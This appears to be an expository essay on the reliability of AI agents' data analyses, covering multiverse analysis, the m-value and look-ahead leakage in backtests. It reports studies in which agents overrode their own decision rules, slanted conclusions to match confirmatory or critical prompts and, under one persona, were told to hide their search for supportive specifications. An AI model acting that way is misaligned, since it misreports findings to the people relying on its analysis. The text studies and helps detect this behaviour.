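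Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule specifies in advance what results would count as support, for example that at least four of six coefficients must be negative with p-values below 0.05. Claude Code's plans contained such a rule in 11 of 20 runs under the neutral prompt and 8 of 20 under the confirmatory prompt. Among the runs without a rule, at least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs concluded "support", compared with 2 of the 9 neutral runs.

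The same counts suggest that a written rule gave little protection against the confirmatory prompt. Since 18 confirmatory runs concluded "support" and only 12 had no rule, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have concluded "support". Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. Only two of the confirmatory conclusions quoted the rule from the plan, compared with ten of the neutral ones.

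In one confirmatory run, the agent acknowledged that its conclusion depended on how it summarized the estimates. The test required by its own plan was not significant, so it relied on a looser count instead. In another run, the agent said after seeing the results that 16 of 18 effects in the expected direction amounted to support. If the 18 estimates were independent and there were no effect, the probability of at least 16 pointing that way would be only 0.0007. But the estimates came from overlapping survey data and the same immigration figures, so one chance pattern could have pushed most of them in the same direction.

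### Pressure to be critical

Users sometimes want a result dismissed rather than supported. Balani and Panda tested pressure in both directions by giving a language model one of four fixed summaries of statistical results, with no data to analyse. The summaries showed a real effect, an apparent effect that a confounder explained, a null result from a study large enough to detect an effect, and a null result from a study of only 24 cases. The prompt was neutral, asked for honesty, or demanded either the strongest positive case or the harshest criticism. They ran each combination of summary and prompt 30 times, and a second language model judged whether each response had reached a wrong conclusion or only slanted its tone. The table shows the percentage of responses with each fault under the last two prompts.

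| Summary | Wrong conclusion, positive prompt | Wrong conclusion, critical prompt | Slanted tone, positive prompt | Slanted tone, critical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 3 | 97 | 47 | 100 |
| Confounded result | 0 | 0 | 13 | 83 |
| Null, large study | 0 | 7 | 90 | 100 |
| Null, small study | 100 | 70 | 97 | 100 |

Most of the responses behind the 100 percent for the small study mistakenly called the result a credible null, when 24 cases were too few to distinguish an absent effect from a missed one. This differs from ordinary sycophancy because the prompt asked for a positive case and these responses did not claim an effect.

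The critical prompt did more harm. In 29 of 30 responses, the model cast doubt on a genuine effect with a p-value of about 10⁻²¹, citing the sample size or results it considered suspiciously uniform. This is partly because the prompt told the model to focus only on weaknesses. A judge might also count a list of fair caveats as a wrong conclusion. All 30 responses concern one summary, so this rate may not hold for other real effects. Still, a manager who asks for brutal criticism of an unwelcome finding should not take the criticism as evidence against it.

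The model never reached a wrong conclusion about the confounded result. The summary marked every group of tasks as failing a robustness check, so the model only had to repeat this, whereas an agent that works from raw data has to think of the check first.

### Do more capable models bend more?

A better analyst might be harder to sway because it understands the evidence, or easier to sway because it sees more defensible routes to an answer and reads its user's wishes more accurately. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on simulated hospital prices before and after a merger. The models could run code, and the prompt asked them to determine the merger's effect, to show that prices rose, or to show that they did not. The experiment produced 2,160 responses, including those for a second dataset that relabelled the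 hospitals as shops.

The merger eventually raised prices by about 8, 10 and 7 percent in three departments and had no effect in three others. The increases built up over months, so a correct analysis that averages all departments over the whole period finds an increase of only about 2 percent. Four of the newest models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, reported much smaller effects when prompted to show no increase than under the neutral prompt. The most accurate models tended to be the least stable, and Allen and Peterson conclude that there is a trade-off between "intelligence" and "integrity".

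The shift in the newest models is well supported, but the trade-off is less certain because of how the study measures stability. For each department, it divides the drop from the neutral estimate to the estimate under negative pressure by the neutral estimate. A drop from 4 percent to 1 percent counts as a 75 percent change, but a drop from an incorrect neutral estimate of 20 percent to 17 percent counts as only 15 percent, although both are drops of 3 percentage points. So a model that exaggerates the effect under the neutral prompt looks both less accurate and more stable.

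The three departments without an effect cause a similar problem. An accurate model reports something close to zero for them, so a fall from 0.2 percent to zero counts as giving in completely. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a neutral estimate that is too high by chance makes a model look both inaccurate and unstable. It is hard to tell which bias is larger without recalculating the scores from absolute changes.

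The accuracy measure also has a weakness. A model that always answered "no effect" would rank near the top of the published chart for accuracy and would be perfectly stable. Its answers would be off by 8, 10 and 7 points in three departments and correct in the others, for an average error of 4.2 points.

The study's averages also mix the design and verdict layers, because they count every conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If a model finds a 1.8 percent increase under both prompts but concludes "no effect" under one of them, its estimate appears to fall from 1.8 percent to zero. Some shifts may also be changes of estimand, since a model asked to show an increase can truthfully report the 8 percent increase in the affected departments instead of the 2 percent increase overall.

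Fourteen models is a small sample for a general claim about capability, and it provides less evidence than 14 unrelated models would, because models from the same company share training methods. The shop dataset has the same statistical structure as the hospital one, so it mainly rules out an explanation specific to health care. A safe reading is that a slanted prompt can still sway a model that scores well on a neutral benchmark. It is still unclear whether greater capability makes the problem worse.

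### Analyses that nobody pushed

Agents also search through many analyses when the user shows no preference. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) examines the choices that agents made with data from Card and Krueger's study of the minimum wage. In one run, Claude explained that it had not led with its most significant finding because choosing the lowest of some 30 p-values would exaggerate the strength of the evidence. That is correct, but Claude had still looked at all of those results. Judging by the traces, the agents seem to have chosen their analyses partly by what seemed sensible and not only by significance, but according to the paper, this does not establish that Claude resists choosing analyses by their results.

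Agents in the APE project at the Social Catalyst Lab produced a larger collection, writing 651 policy evaluations with real data and no human guidance. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes a post whose author used Claude Code to collect all 651 and an OpenAI model to analyse them. Although the title is a question about whether the agents p-hack, the author mainly wanted to learn how they imagine a persuasive evaluation should read.

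A simple test for p-hacking across many papers compares how many headline estimates fall just above the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors with how many fall just below it. If nobody selects results, the two counts should be about equal. If 40 papers have headline estimates between 1.76 and 2.16 standard errors from zero, a split of 20 and 20 would be unremarkable, but 30 above and 10 below would have a p-value of about 0.002.

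Such a pattern would reveal selection in the collection without identifying the papers responsible. An even split would not show that the agents were unbiased, because an agent with many choices can push an estimate far past the threshold, and an agent that changes only its verdict does not change the distribution of estimates.

### Checking for a slant

Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question with confirming, opposing and neutral wording. The school could ask an agent to show that offering tutoring raised scores, to show that it did not, and to estimate the effect of the offer. Each run needs a new session so the agent cannot see the other versions. Five runs of each version would cost roughly $14 to $113 at the prices Kohler and colleagues recorded.

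The school should compare the estimates and the verdicts separately. If the wording changed the verdicts as much as it changed Claude Code's in the immigration study, from 10 to 90 percent support, the majority verdicts from five runs per wording would differ about 98 percent of the time. The school would need about 250 runs per wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift as small as Codex's, from 15 to 25 percent.

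The school should compare the gap in estimates between wordings with the spread among the neutral runs, not with the standard error. Every run uses the same pupils, so the luck of the lottery affects all of them alike, and any difference between runs comes from the agent's choices. If the wordings produce similar estimates, the wording didn't matter, but the estimates could still be wrong.

The school should use the result from the neutral version, in which both the prompt and the files in the agent's folder have to be neutral. The agent reads those files, and a draft press release or a spreadsheet named "tutoring_success" would reveal the hoped-for answer. The school can also label the two groups A and B without telling the agent which one had tutoring. The agent can then still search for a significant difference, but it cannot know which direction the school hopes for.

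The decision rule needs the most care because Claude Code's own rules seldom restrained it. A person should write the rule before the agent starts and name the one specification it applies to. A short script should then produce the verdict from the estimate. If the rule covers several outcomes, it also needs a correction for multiple tests.

Suppose the school considers a gain of 2 points worth paying for. Its rule could be to continue the programme if the whole 95 percent interval lies above 2, stop if the whole interval lies below 2, and otherwise call the result undecided. The trial's interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points, so the result is undecided, even if the agent calls the programme a success.

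## Would other defensible analyses have reached the same conclusion?

Even an analyst with no preferred answer has to pick one specification from many reasonable ones, and another careful analyst might pick differently. If reasonable specifications lead to different conclusions, the reported conclusion depends partly on who did the analysis. Until recently, the main way to find out whether they do was to have many people analyse the same data independently.

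### What happens when many people analyse the same data

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference in that direction, and nine found no significant difference. The teams' odds ratios (the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players divided by the odds for light-skinned players) ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31.

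The split of 20 to 9 may exaggerate the disagreement, because two teams with nearly the same estimate can get p-values of 0.04 and 0.06. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. The range of the estimates is more worrying. Every team had data on the same players and matches, so the differences must come from the teams' choices or mistakes rather than sampling luck. The 29 teams used 21 different sets of control variables.

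*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022) describes a larger project in which 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates and conclusions diverged widely, and their expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted their results. The organisers classified every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95 percent of the variance in the estimates remained unexplained. Claude Code and Codex later analysed the same survey data in the experiment on confirmatory prompts described earlier.

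Both projects studied a single question, which might have been unusually sensitive to the analyst's choices. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), led by Balázs Aczél and Barnabás Szászi, covers a random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts reanalysed one claim from each study, choosing their own methods. In total, 457 analysts did 504 reanalyses, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Same Data, Different Results* (2026).

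Only 34 percent of the reanalyses gave an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, which would be half a point in the tutoring trial. 57 percent came within 0.2 standard deviations. Conclusions agreed more often than estimates did. 74 percent of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite effect. So when another analyst disagrees with a published finding in these fields, they have usually found no clear effect rather than the opposite one. Observational studies, which leave the analyst more choices, were less robust than experiments.

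### Multiverses and specification curves

A multiverse analysis lets one analyst explore many of these choices without recruiting other teams. The analyst lists the decisions, often called forks, and the reasonable options for each, runs every combination, and reports all the results.

Suppose the school from the tutoring example has three choices to make: whether to adjust for last year's scores, whether to leave out pupils who joined mid-year, and whether to trim the most extreme marks. Two options for each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications. The simplest gave an estimated effect of 3 points. If adjusting lowers the estimate by 0.5, leaving out the late joiners raises it by 0.4 and trimming lowers it by 0.3, the eight estimates are 2.2, 2.5, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4.

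A specification curve is a chart of these results. It plots the estimates from lowest to highest, each with its confidence interval, and marks below each one which options produced it. The school could see from the chart that three of the four lowest estimates adjust for last year's scores. The standard error is 1.4 points without that adjustment and 1.2 with it, so six of the eight specifications have p-values below 0.05 and two have p-values slightly above. But under the school's rule from the previous section, all eight results are undecided, because every 95 percent interval includes 2 points, the smallest gain worth paying for.

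The six significant results all come from the same 200 pupils, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. To test the whole set, the school could again shuffle who won a place, rerun all eight specifications, and repeat this many times to see how often at least six are significant.

The number of specifications grows quickly with the number of forks. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, study whether a futures market became more efficient. Their multiverse has seven forks with two to five options each, which makes 1,440 specifications. A larger multiverse isn't necessarily more complete, since it contains only the options its builder thought of.

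### Thousands of AI analysts

Instead of listing the options, researchers can have AI agents analyze the data many separate times. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran agents 4,946 times on three questions. The first was the red-card question. The second was whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, which the agents tested on data from a randomized trial. The third was whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that better match the ideology they claim. The agents used four language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

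Each agent received the data, the hypothesis and an exact estimand. It chose everything else itself and had to state whether the hypothesis was supported. An AI auditor, also running Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full trace of each run and rejected about a third for faults such as invented results, the wrong estimand or missing measures of uncertainty.

The remaining runs still disagreed. On television news, valid runs produced estimates on both sides of zero. These estimates reflected ordinary choices, such as how many control variables to include, how to calculate standard errors and whether to combine survey years.

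Bertran and colleagues also varied the agent's instructions, using five "personas". One was neutral, a sceptical one expected the hypothesis to be false, and another expected it to be true. The other two told the agent to search for the most supportive defensible specification, and the more extreme of these also told it not to mention this in the report. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most extreme persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on television news and 66 on programming. The auditor rejected 57 percent of runs under the most extreme persona and 21 percent under the sceptical one. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in support but did not close it.

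Most of that gap comes from the instruction to search. The personas that merely expected the hypothesis to be true or false differed only modestly. Alizadeh and colleagues likewise found no detectable effect when they told agents that they personally believed the immigration hypothesis.

The auditor's judgement also affects these results. Under the three personas that weren't told to search, the auditor rejected only 3 to 8 percent of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 13 to 31 percent of those by the other models. Sonnet may have been the best analyst of the four, but the auditor ran on the same model and may have missed the same errors.

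### When almost every run makes the same choice

Huang and colleagues found much less variety, at least in method. They compared GPT-5.2 with 164 human teams from an earlier project, who had tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock-index futures. The model received the same instructions as the teams, and the researchers collected 158 runs. The data were confidential, so the model had no access to them. It wrote code from a description of the dataset, the researchers' system ran the code locally, and the model fixed any errors.

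The table compares some of the choices in tests of whether the market had become more efficient.

| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a straight-line trend | 36% | 100% |
| Average the relative changes | 58% | 0% |
| Trim or cap outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Remove the opening or closing period | 24% | 0% |
| Use daily data | 32% | 1% |

This uniformity produced almost identical answers to a simple question, how the share of trading done for clients had changed. The 10th and 75th percentiles of the AI estimates were both a fall of 3.7 percent a year, while those of the human estimates were falls of 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On market efficiency, the middle half of the AI estimates spanned 4.2 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the human estimates. The one clear exception was how often clients used market orders. The top tenth of the AI estimates started at an increase of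 120 percent a year, and the top tenth of the human estimates started at 1 percent.

Agreement among runs of one model is therefore weak evidence that a conclusion is robust. If 158 runs all fit a straight line, they don't show whether the conclusion depends on that choice. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices, so switching to a related model may not help much.

The uncommon choice can also be the better one. Suppose the clients' share of trading alternates between 40 and 50 percent from day to day, with no trend. The daily changes are +25 and −20 percent, which average +2.5 percent. Compounded over 250 trading days, that average implies almost 480-fold growth in a year. Some human teams averaged relative changes in daily data, and the AI runs did not. Huang and colleagues define an "AI error" as any departure from the human distribution, but they acknowledge that researchers should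 welcome a departure that avoids this kind of bias.

### How a belief can become a result

The strongest evidence that an agent's stated beliefs can change its findings comes from *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), a separate study from P-Bench. It used two opposing personas for each of four disputed questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. On the first question, one agent's persona favoured much tougher immigration laws and the other's favoured much looser ones. Both agents had to analyse the data rigorously, and neither had instructions to find a particular result.

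The study ran 160 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, 20 for each combination of persona and question. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, with access to its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. The reported results come from the 137 agents whose final analyses passed an AI review for major errors.

On all four questions, the reported effects differed in the direction the personas favored. For immigration, the two groups' estimates differed by an average of 0.020, or a 2-percentage-point difference in the estimated change in support for welfare for each percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population.

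The system logged every specification, so Miao and colleagues could see when the gap between the two personas' estimates appeared. In the first round, the average estimates were almost the same. They moved apart as the agents used each round's results to decide what to try next ("exploration"), and moved further apart when the agents chose which result to report ("selection").

The traces show that each step could look reasonable even though the agents were biased in which results they chose to re-examine. Two agents with opposing personas ran the same kind of simple regression and got similar negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent treated them as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and decided to look only at changes within each country. That concern is sensible,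 and across all the logged specifications this adjustment made a positive estimate somewhat less likely.

To test whether the gap would appear without a real relationship in the data, the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years and repeated the experiment. The gap shrank to 0.008, two fifths of its original size, so exploration and selection could produce a gap that large from a chance pattern.

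These agents responded to beliefs much more than the agents tested by Bertran and colleagues or Alizadeh and colleagues, and the instructions probably explain why. Miao and colleagues required 100 specifications, reminded the agent of its perspective before every round, and told it to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when an agent with a strong view searches widely, but not that mentioning a belief in an ordinary prompt has the same effect. The gap persisted when the researchers fixed the estimand and when they replaced Claude Code with Codex running GPT-5.4.

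### The disputed human comparison

Miao and colleagues report that the agents reproduced 72 percent of the "ideological gap" among human researchers, which they put at 0.028. The human data come from the immigration project with 73 teams. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed 1,253 estimates from 71 of those teams, which had stated their views on immigration law before they began. The average estimate was 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration and −0.019 for teams that opposed it. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines and experience, the gap grew from 0.033 to 0.085 (p = 0.008).

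Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, argue that this result depends on a coding error. They say the study's coding of its variables effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the gap is no longer significant once those estimates are included. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, explains that each of these teams was the only one in its category of disciplines. When a regression has a separate term for a category with only one team, that term absorbs the team's average result, so the team's estimates contribute nothing to the estimated association with ideology.

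The post quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's specification curve, in which 81 of 84 models show no significant effect of ideology. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. The 84 models don't settle the matter, because critics of the result chose them, just as its proponents chose the original three.

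Another problem with the 72 percent is that Miao and colleagues gave their agents opinions about immigration law but sorted the human teams by whether they believed that immigration reduces support for welfare. Someone can favour immigration and still believe that. This makes the comparison with humans unreliable, but the finding about agents doesn't depend on it. The researchers assigned the personas themselves, so nothing else differed systematically between the two groups of agents.

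### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value as a companion to the p-value, which is calculated for a single, fixed analysis. The m-value measures how extreme a reported result is among the results that other defensible analyses of the same data would give.

Let t₀ be the reported result and T the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones. Then

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t₀) and P(T ≥ t₀).

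The factor of 2 accounts for both ends of the distribution, as in a two-sided p-value. If a reported result is drawn at random from the defensible analyses, its m-value is below 0.05 about 5 percent of the time.

Suppose the school reports a gain of 3.4 points, the highest of its eight estimates. One of the eight is at least that high, so m = 2 × 1/8 = 0.25, the lowest m-value possible for any of eight estimates. If agents instead produce 200 defensible specifications, the school reports a gain of 5.1 points, and only three of the 200 estimates are at least that high, then m = 2 × 3/200 = 0.03. The reported gain is therefore unusually large for this dataset.

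With 200 independent specifications, this m-value would have a standard error of about 0.017. But specifications from the same run are not independent, so Miao and colleagues calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

The specifications come from a method called the Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs and one with no stated belief. Several agents then explore the data under each persona while the system logs every specification they fit. A reviewer removes specifications with major errors, and the rest form the reference set for the m-value. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced more than 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 remained after review. This cost about $100.

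The middle 95 percent of these results ran from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above it, so the same data can support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95 percent of effect sizes covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average specification's 95 percent confidence interval. A reader who saw only one analysis and its interval would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

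Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from 42 of the human teams. If these had been random draws from the reference set, 5 percent would have had m-values below 0.05, but 13.5 percent did. Among statistically significant results, 40 percent of the human ones had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7 percent of the agents'. One human analysis estimated an effect 12.2 standard errors below zero and had an m-value of 0.03.

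The researchers regard this pattern as consistent with substantial selective reporting, which is plausible, but errors could also produce it. Only the agents' specifications had to pass a review. A human team that ignored clustering within countries could get a result many standard errors from zero without reporting selectively. About a fifth of the human specifications also used types of model that the agents never tried.

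### What an m-value depends on

An m-value can change with the agents that generate the reference set. Suppose the school's 200 specifications came from agents with neutral prompts. The school then adds 400 from agents with strong views for or against tutoring, and 21 of the new specifications estimate a gain of at least 5.1 points. The m-value rises from 0.03 to 2 × 24/600 = 0.08, although neither the data nor the reported result has changed. Someone could therefore defend an extreme result by adding agents with more extreme personas. Conversely, if the specifications were as uniform as GPT-5.2's on client trading, ordinary human choices would look suspicious.

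Miao and colleagues say that an m-value has meaning only in relation to a stated way of generating analyses. To see how much this matters, they built a second reference set with Codex and GPT-5.4. The two sets agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93 percent of the 897 human results. But they disagreed on about 63 results, and only about 121 were below 0.05. If both sets put a similar number of results below 0.05, roughly a quarter of those below it in one set would not be below it in the other. The reference set is good enough to show that a result is near the edge of the range, but not to support a strict cutoff at 0.05.

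An m-value also gives equal weight to every specification that passes the review, although some are much better than others. In the reading programme described earlier, a t-test that ignored classrooms put the effect 2.5 standard errors from zero, and the correct analysis put it at 1.36. Suppose 98 of 100 agents run the t-test, two account for the classrooms, and the reviewer passes them all. If the results are compared in standard errors, as Miao and colleagues compared the human results, the correct analysis has an m-value of 2 × 2/100 = 0.04 and looks selectively reported. An m-value is therefore no more trustworthy than the review that decides which analyses are defensible.

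Defensible analyses can also disagree because they estimate different things. In the immigration data, the choice of immigration measure most strongly influenced whether the estimate was positive. Specifications using the share of residents born abroad tended to give negative estimates, while those using the recent flow of migrants tended to give positive ones. Both findings could be true, since a large settled immigrant population might affect public opinion differently from a sudden increase in arrivals. The specifications also covered six outcomes, including support for public health care, housing and government-provided jobs.

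Even the units differ, since a change of one percentage point is modest for the share of residents born abroad but very large for a year's net migration. Putting both on one curve makes the effects look more inconsistent than they are. Someone with a specific question, such as how arrivals affect support for public housing, could discard most of the 4,392 specifications before looking at their results. But different estimands can't explain all the disagreement, since the gap between personas remained when Miao and colleagues fixed the outcome and the immigration measure, and Bertran and colleagues had also fixed the estimand.

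Finally, a high m-value doesn't mean that other analyses agree. In the immigration data, a result 2.5 standard errors below zero has a p-value of 0.012 and lies well within the agents' range, so its m-value would not be low. Yet nearly three in ten of the agents' estimates were not negative. A low m-value can indicate that someone may have picked an extreme result. To learn whether other analysts would have reached the same conclusion, a reader needs the share of defensible specifications that support it.

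### Running the check on a new analysis

Before the school runs more agents, it should choose its estimand, for example the effect of offering tutoring on the June test score. It can then have agents from at least two unrelated model families analyse the data with a neutral prompt. A person who knows the school should add options that all the agents missed. Miao and colleagues paid about $0.016 per specification, and at that price computing costs will rarely limit how many the school can run.

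Whoever removes the unsound specifications should judge them without seeing the estimates, so that a preference for one answer can't influence which ones are removed. The reviewers in the study by Miao and colleagues worked from descriptions of the outcome, sample, controls and model. The school should then apply its decision rule to each remaining specification and report how many led to each decision.

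If the answer depends mostly on one choice, the school should find out which option fits its question rather than go with the majority of analyses. Suppose most specifications that leave out the late joiners support continuing the programme, but most that include them do not. The teachers can say whether late joiners could have won a place in the lottery. If so, the analysis should include them, even if most of the agents left them out.

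A reader of a finished report can run a narrower version of the check by giving agents the data and only the report's description of its methods. Bertran and colleagues did this with one human team's red-card analysis. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the choices the team hadn't written down made little difference. If the estimates had scattered, comparing the agents' scripts would have shown which missing detail caused the spread. This version tests only whether the description determines the result, so a biased but fully described specification would pass.

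## Did the analysis use information from the future?

Many analyses of the same data can agree and all be wrong because they use a column that was filled in after the outcome they are trying to predict. Suppose the school wants to predict each January which pupils will fail the June maths test. Its records include a column for referral to summer classes, which teachers fill in after the test. Almost any model that uses this column will look excellent on past years but fail next January, when the column is still empty.

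Look-ahead leakage is the use of information that was not yet available at the time of the forecast or decision. It can ruin a backtest, which is a test of a forecasting or trading rule on historical data. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) cites a count of 648 published papers in 30 scientific fields with some kind of data leakage. The most detailed measurements of look-ahead leakage come from finance.

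The usual precaution is a chronological split, fitting the model on earlier data and testing it on later data. This stops the model from learning from the test years, but it doesn't control what each row of the test data contains. If the school fits its model on pupils from 2015 to 2022 and tests it on pupils from 2023, the split is correct, but the 2023 rows still include the referrals. A chronological split is therefore not enough, because every number used in a decision must have been available when that decision was made.

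Many studies of trading agents do not even report a chronological split of their data. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, reviewed 80 studies that tested such agents in backtests, simulations or live markets. Of these, 50 reported such a split, 48 reported how they handled companies that had disappeared, and 47 reported when trades took place. Some of the others may have taken these precautions without reporting them, but readers cannot tell which.

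### How the future gets into a backtest

Moving averages are often used to smooth prices, and a centred moving average includes future prices. Suppose a share closes at 100 every day for two weeks, up to and including Wednesday, then at 110 on Thursday and 115 on Friday. A trailing five-day average for Wednesday uses that day and the four before it, so it is 100. A centred average uses Monday to Friday, so it is (100 + 100 + 100 + 110 + 115)/5 = 105. If the share had instead fallen to 90 and 85, the centred average would be 95. The gap between Wednesday's centred average and Wednesday's price therefore shows which way the price moves next.

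The gap helps predict Thursday's change even when earlier prices vary. It equals one fifth of (2 × Thursday's change + Friday's change − 2 × Wednesday's change − Tuesday's change). If daily changes are independent and equally variable, nothing known on Wednesday can predict Thursday's change, yet the gap correlates with it at 2/√10, or 0.63. A model that also has the earlier prices can remove the Tuesday and Wednesday terms, which raises the correlation to 2/√5, or 0.89. Genuine signals are far weaker. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), Luo, Huang and colleagues trained a small language model to write trading signals for Chinese shares, and these correlated with returns over the next ten days at about 0.03.

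Centred averages are sensible for charting past data, and in the Python library pandas, one option switches an average from trailing to centred. An agent can therefore introduce this leak with code that looks normal.

Preprocessing leaks future information when the agent prepares the whole dataset before splitting it. Normalizing a variable means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If both are calculated from all the years together, every value from 2016 depends slightly on data from 2024. Filling gaps can leak much more. If Wednesday's price is missing and the agent fills it with the midpoint of Tuesday's and Thursday's, Wednesday's row contains half of the change from Tuesday to Thursday. Attaching a monthly total to each day has a similar effect, since the row for 3 March then includes sales from the next 28 days.

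Future information is harder to notice when it comes from revised figures. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, distinguishes the period a figure describes (its reference time) from when people could first read it (its availability). Suppose a company announces on 25 April that it made £10 million from January to March, then corrects this to £4 million in November. A decision on 1 April can use neither figure, and one in May can use only the £10 million. A database that stores only the latest figure gives £4 million for both dates, so a trading rule backtested on it would avoid the company's shares months before the correction.

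A list of companies can also contain information from the future. Suppose 100 companies are trading in 2016. Five of them fail and lose investors everything, and the other 95 return 8 percent, so the average return is 2.6 percent. An agent that downloads today's list of companies and looks up their old prices will find only the 95 survivors and report 8 percent.

Some backtests assume a trade at a price from before the signal could have been known. A daily price record usually holds the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices and the number of shares traded. If the agent calculates a signal from the full record and then assumes it bought at that day's opening price, it has based the purchase on information that wasn't available until the market closed.

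The last way future data can enter an analysis is through Python's list numbering, in which position −1 means the last item, −2 the one before it, and so on. If a script looks back 200 days from day 50, it calculates position −150. Python then returns the price 150 rows from the end of the data, which may be years later, instead of an error message. Luo and colleagues warn that code written by language models is particularly prone to mistakes of this kind.

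### Changing one rule at a time

*When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much several of these leaks inflate a backtest. The researchers used daily prices for 439 large US companies and 186 large Chinese ones, and tested each year from 2016 to 2024 separately. In the clean version, a model ranks the companies after the market closes, using only what was known by then. The strategy buys equal amounts of the top tenth at the next morning's opening price and pays a small trading cost. The researchers then changed one rule at a time and kept the data, split, model and costs the same.

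They measured performance mainly by the annualized Sharpe ratio. For daily returns, this is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, multiplied by √252 because a year has about 252 trading days. The table shows results for three of the six models, on US companies with forecasts five days ahead. Ridge regression is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, an LSTM is a neural network for sequences, and the momentum rule ranks companies by their return over the past 20 days.

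| | Ridge regression | LSTM | Momentum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Sharpe ratio | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Change with centred features | +19.43 | +4.67 | 0.00 |
| Change with trades at the same day's opening price | +21.65 | +4.26 | +5.41 |
| Change with trades at the same day's closing price | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.03 |
| Change with correlations that include future returns | −0.05 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
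| Change with normalization over all years | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

If returns followed a bell curve, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.68 would lose money on about 48 percent of days and in about one year in four. The ridge regression with centred features has a ratio of 20.11, so it would lose money on about 10 percent of days and practically never over a whole year. The chronological split was correct in both versions. For ridge regression, centred features and same-day opening trades inflated the ratio in all nine years in both countries.

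No experienced investor would believe a ratio of 20. Occasional leaks are more dangerous because they produce believable results. If the centred feature leaked on just one trading day a month, the ratio would rise from 0.68 to roughly 1.6, a believable figure for a good strategy.

Even the clean version may use some information from the future. The US panel contains at least 422 of the same 439 companies on every day from 2010 to 2024. Stock index membership changes much more than that over 15 years, so the panel probably leaves out many companies that failed or shrank. Zhang and colleagues say they did not fully reconstruct past membership. The ratio of 0.68 may therefore be somewhat too high, but the comparisons between versions are still fair because they all use the same companies.

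### Why leaks differ so much in size

A leak inflates a backtest a lot when it reveals how each share will move while the strategy holds it and the model can use that information. The centred features meet both conditions. Zhang and colleagues implemented them as trailing windows shifted three days into the future. The strategy's daily profit comes from the price change between one morning's opening and the next, and the three leaked days cover that whole period. A full day's record likewise reveals most of the profit on a share bought at that day's opening price.

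The other leaks reveal little about which shares will rise. Correlations that include future returns show which shares will move together, but not in which direction. In practice, a trader can't buy at the same closing price that the signal uses, because the order would have to arrive before the price is known. But all the profit comes after the close, and the signal uses no data from after it.

Normalizing over all years has almost no effect on the ridge regression because it only changes the units. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change an ordinary regression's predictions, since the coefficients adjust to compensate. The penalty in a ridge regression does depend on the units, but it is negligible here because the data has hundreds of thousands of rows.

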